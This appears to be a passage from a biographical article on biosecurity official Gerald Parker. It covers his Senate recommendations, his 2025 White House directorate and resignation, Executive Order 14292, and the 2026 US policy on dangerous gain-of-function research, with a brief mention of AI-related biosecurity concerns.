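Parker's main recommendation to the Senate was an independent authority to take over the federal government's security-related biosafety work. It would review dangerous proposals from every department and from privately funded laboratories, check that institutions were identifying them correctly, and advise scientists who were unsure of the rules. He preferred the British system to the American one largely because Britain's biosafety regulator belongs to a department that does not fund life-science research or run laboratories.

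Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used Parker's position to argue for independence. He told the senators that Parker, as chair of the NSABB, reported to a department whose research he was supposed to oversee, and that the department could dismiss or ignore him. Parker was slightly more cautious about the idea than Esvelt. In his written testimony of 2023, he had asked for a study of the alternatives first and warned against adding bureaucracy. When a House member suggested placing the authority in ASPR, Parker doubted that his old office was suitable. He thought a regulatory agency might be better, but said it would be hard to find an arrangement that did not stifle research.

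Independence would address the conflict of interest, but it would not by itself bring unreported projects to light. Senator Rand Paul said at the hearing that the HHS reviewers under the 2017 policy had complained that they could examine only what agencies gave them. The day before, Paul had introduced a bill to create an independent board that would have to approve high-risk projects before the government released any money. The authority Parker proposed would have had a broader role, including checking how institutions identified such projects. *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized a version of the bill introduced in March 2025 for concentrating on the start of research rather than its conduct, and for reserving only one of nine seats for someone with a biosafety background.

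Parker wanted a confidential, no-fault system, modeled on the one in American aviation, in which laboratory workers could report accidents and near misses without fear of punishment unless they had committed a crime or intentional misconduct. Laboratories already had to report incidents with select agents. In 2019 they filed 219 reports of possible exposures or releases, and 1,076 people were referred for medical assessment, but nobody fell ill. The public saw only the totals, and there was no system for reporting near misses, so laboratories had little chance to learn from what went wrong elsewhere. Wolinetz, who disagreed with Parker about the risks of regulation, also supported a system of this kind.

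He also asked for a national registry of high-containment laboratories. The government could not accurately count the country's BSL-3 laboratories unless they were registered to handle select agents. He suggested a simpler or voluntary registry for BSL-2 laboratories, which are much more common. In 2023 he had proposed that Congress consider restricting the most dangerous experiments to a single site, NBACC, the forensic center he had once directed. This would have spared universities the burden of oversight, but his 2024 recommendations do not include the idea.

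Parker's last major proposal was for Congress to write into law the provisions of a White House framework for screening orders to companies that make custom DNA. As evidence for such a law, Esvelt told the committee that his team, with the FBI's approval, had used a false name to order DNA from a dangerous virus and that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped it, all legally.

At the same hearing Paul asked Parker whether he was still head of the NSABB. Parker answered only that he was still a member and was speaking for himself. In January 2025 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense announced that HHS had named Rachel Levinson, another board member, to succeed him as chair.

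## The White House post of 2025 and the return to Texas

Parker started work at the White House in early February 2025, and several news outlets misreported his job. CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* cited two unnamed officials who said that President Trump had chosen him to head the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). Other outlets repeated the story, including CIDRAP in *Trump names One Health expert to lead pandemic response office*.

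Parker never held that position. He had instead run the biosecurity and pandemic response directorate of the National Security Council (NSC), as the journalist Katherine Eban reported on July 30, 2025, in STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*. *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*, a newsletter by hogvet51, reproduced her main findings. Eban relied on anonymous officials, as CBS News had, but a former leader of OPPR gave the same account in Think Global Health.

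A 2022 law, passed after COVID-19, required OPPR, and the office opened in July 2023. It has its own director, and its task is to prepare the whole government for epidemics and coordinate the response to them. The NSC coordinates security policy for the president, and its staff works in directorates, each led by a senior director. A president can merge or empty a directorate at will but has less freedom, at least on paper, to do without an office that a statute requires. Parker, as a senior director, had no statutory mandate, and his team was a small group left over from the previous administration.

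The first reports that Parker would lead OPPR may have reflected a real plan, since the former OPPR leader wrote that the appointment "never came to fruition". The White House did not correct them. As OPPR shrank from six people when Trump took office to none by the end of June, Parker took over some of its work and supervised one of its staff. Some of Trump's advisers had also talked of moving OPPR into the NSC, so reporters could easily have mistaken Parker's directorate for the merged office. In July 2026, after he had left, NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* still mistakenly described him as the official appointed to lead OPPR.

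Experts welcomed his selection. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated President Biden's response to COVID-19 and had criticized many of Trump's choices, told CBS News that "this one is a very good choice". He called Parker serious and not particularly partisan, and thought his knowledge of animal health would help with bird flu, which was spreading through poultry and dairy herds. Some of the optimism depended on the mistake, because people took the news as a sign that Trump would keep OPPR, which he had threatened to close. One health official already worried that Parker would have too few staff.

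### Executive Order 14292

The main biosecurity policy of Parker's six months at the White House was Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy on DURC and PEPPs was due to take effect. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. The work must also seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to a drug, escape from a vaccine, a new range of hosts or the revival of an extinct pathogen. These outcomes closely follow the list the government had used to define DURC since 2012.

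The order told agencies to stop funding this research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" such as China, or in any country without adequate oversight. They also had to stop funding other life-science research in those places if it could threaten public health or security. Within the United States, the order paused federally funded work of this kind at least until a new policy was ready. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's first notice on the order, issued two days after it, and another on June 18 about terminating or suspending projects.

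The order also set three deadlines for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), working with the national security adviser and the agencies. OSTP had to revise or replace the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA within 90 days (by August 3) and the 2024 policy within 120 days (by September 2). Within 180 days (by November 1), it had to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and propose any legislation the strategy needed. It missed the first deadline by 15 months and the second by more than ten months.

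It is uncertain how much of the order was Parker's work. In an April 2025 article that BizPac Review republished, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that he was steering it. The article said he had excluded the agencies that had long championed gain-of-function research, chiefly NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The source was an unnamed person who had worked with the NSC, and Parker did not respond to requests for comment. After the signing, the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025) again reported that he had not sought NIH's input. The second article is not independent confirmation because it came from the same newswire, and neither article names an official who supported the claim.

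Parker very probably had a hand in the order, since it gives the national security adviser a part in most of the tasks and Parker ran the biosecurity directorate on the NSC staff. His role in excluding the institute is less certain, although the exclusion would fit his view that agencies should not judge research they pay for. The newswire's source had also expected a ban on the research at home and abroad, and possibly criminal penalties. The signed order was milder, with no criminal penalties, and left the details to several agencies, including NIH's parent department. It is unknown whether Parker favored the tougher version.

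### His recommendations and the 2026 policy

In January 2025, just before he joined the White House, Parker and four colleagues published a detailed plan. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) expanded on the independent agency he had recommended to the Senate. The order left many of the same questions to a later policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026). Parker had left about a year earlier, so he is not responsible for its details.

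He got part of the independent oversight he wanted. Snyder and colleagues proposed an agency that would report to the president and review every PEPP project itself. The order called for "top-down independent oversight", and the 2026 policy provides for a single government-wide review body to replace separate departmental ones. Each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work raises no concern, which partly addresses his earlier worry about projects that investigators fail to flag. But the funding agencies set up the body, and they still make the final decisions on their own grants. Snyder and colleagues also wanted the new agency to oversee NIH's existing biosafety guidelines, but NIH would keep its role in biosafety under the draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August to replace them.

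The 2026 policy departs most from his advice by banning federal funding for any project that meets its definition of DURC. His advisory board had wanted a similarly broad definition, but only to decide which projects needed review. The review body now examines borderline projects to make sure they stay outside the definition. Snyder and colleagues wanted to keep a review process based on the 2024 policy and move most decisions on ordinary DURC projects from funding agencies to universities. They also wanted closer attention to animal and plant pathogens, which the 2026 policy does cover explicitly.

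Under a footnote in the policy, officials are to weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its potential harm, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the same experiment is prohibited. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thought the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language feature *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

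The penalties are also far from what Parker wanted. Snyder and colleagues wanted regulators to treat most violations as opportunities to learn, and to punish people immediately only for recklessness or intentional wrongdoing. Under the order, one grantee's violation can cost an institution its current federal funding and make it ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. The 2026 policy allows the same penalties when a scientist fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result. The threat to a university's grants gives its researchers a strong reason not to report near misses, and neither document creates the no-fault system for reporting accidents that Parker had recommended.

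The policy also gave universities the kind of unfunded duties he had warned about. Universities whose research might fall under it must have a review panel of at least five experts, have an official certify their grant applications, and train researchers every year.

Privately funded research remains mostly outside the rules. Snyder and colleagues wanted binding regulations for all laboratories, whoever paid for the work. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded projects of this kind each year, but those with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take legislation. The order had required a strategy by November 2025, but the policy leaves further measures for a working group to explore.

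The new rules on synthetic DNA, issued on November 5, 2026, have the same gap. They require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, which must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. The rules take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praised the rules' testing and penalties but called on Congress to cover private buyers too. Parker had asked senators for a screening law in 2024, and bipartisan bills were before both chambers when the rules came out.

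In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the July 2026 policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology, which had praised the proposals of Parker's board in 2023, objected that the banned categories were too broad. It warned that shutting down such work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

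The pause that began in 2025 gives some support to that objection. Huxiu reported that forty suspended projects were to stay suspended under the new policy, and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a strange main target for a measure against pandemics, and research on it is well outside the few experiments that Parker wanted to control. The pause was to last until agencies had issued their guidance and set up the review body, with deadlines from October 2026 to January 2027.

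### Resignation

Parker resigned in the summer of 2025. Eban's sources told her that he spent months trying to build up his directorate but could not bring in more officials, and that by the end he had no dedicated administrative staff. In a passage that hogvet51 reproduced, one person familiar with the situation compared his position to "sitting next to the light tower when it's off". After he left, the directorate had one part-time employee and OPPR had nobody.

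The White House called the claim that it had lost biosecurity expertise "fake news" and said the work had moved to the Homeland Security Council, which advises the president on domestic security. This does not really contradict Eban's account. A presidential memorandum in January had specified that a single staff would serve both that council and the National Security Council, so the move did not by itself add anyone. Several officials told Eban that the directorate was not functioning, whichever council it belonged to.

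The exact date of Parker's departure is unclear. Eban wrote in her article that he had resigned "in recent weeks", but in her post about the article she wrote that he had departed "last week", which would mean late July. The former OPPR leader also dated Parker's resignation to July. The accounts are compatible if he gave notice before his last day. Parker has not explained his resignation on the record, so the evidence that he left because of the staffing problem comes from other people, most of them anonymous.

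His departure may have contributed to the long delay in carrying out the executive order. In July 2026 a former government official told NOTUS that the new policies were unfinished because the people responsible for them at the NSC and OSTP kept leaving.

### The two offices in 2026

The White House began to refill both offices in the summer of 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In early July it put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official on loan from HHS, in charge of OPPR. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials thought both were well qualified, but NOTUS found that each office had only one such specialist. At its peak in 2024, OPPR had employed 15 people by NOTUS's count, or more than 20 by its former leader's. The White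 House said that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together.

It was also unclear which plans the government was using. Under Biden, OPPR had written a playbook for outbreaks, which it passed to the NSC as its staff left. On July 16, 2026, American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with OPPR and HHS for the playbook and current preparedness plans. It also asked for records of meetings OPPR had convened, Brenner's communications about disease threats, and ethics and personnel records on her appointment. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity.

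### Back at Texas A&M

Parker returned to Texas A&M as associate dean for Global One Health. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, appointed him chair of their Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats. The committee advises ASPR, his old office at HHS. Its early work concerns crisis standards of care, which guide hospitals when they have more patients than they can treat normally. "I think it is significant that a veterinarian is doing this," he said in Texas A&M's announcement.

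The committee may later study disease surveillance that uses artificial intelligence, but Parker has said little on record about AI and biological risk in his own name. The fullest statement is in the January 2025 plan, on which he was the last of five authors. Snyder and colleagues warned that AI design tools might let someone create a working substitute for a regulated toxin that DNA screening would miss. They also warned that chatbots could guide people without specialist training through making a virus from synthetic DNA. They thought these risks made it more urgent to close gaps in biosecurity, and they wanted developers to build safeguards into AI systems early. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 prohibits purely computational design only if it involves a foreign country or entity of concern, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous organism designed that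 way. It also directs OSTP to convene a group to monitor advances in AI and biology.
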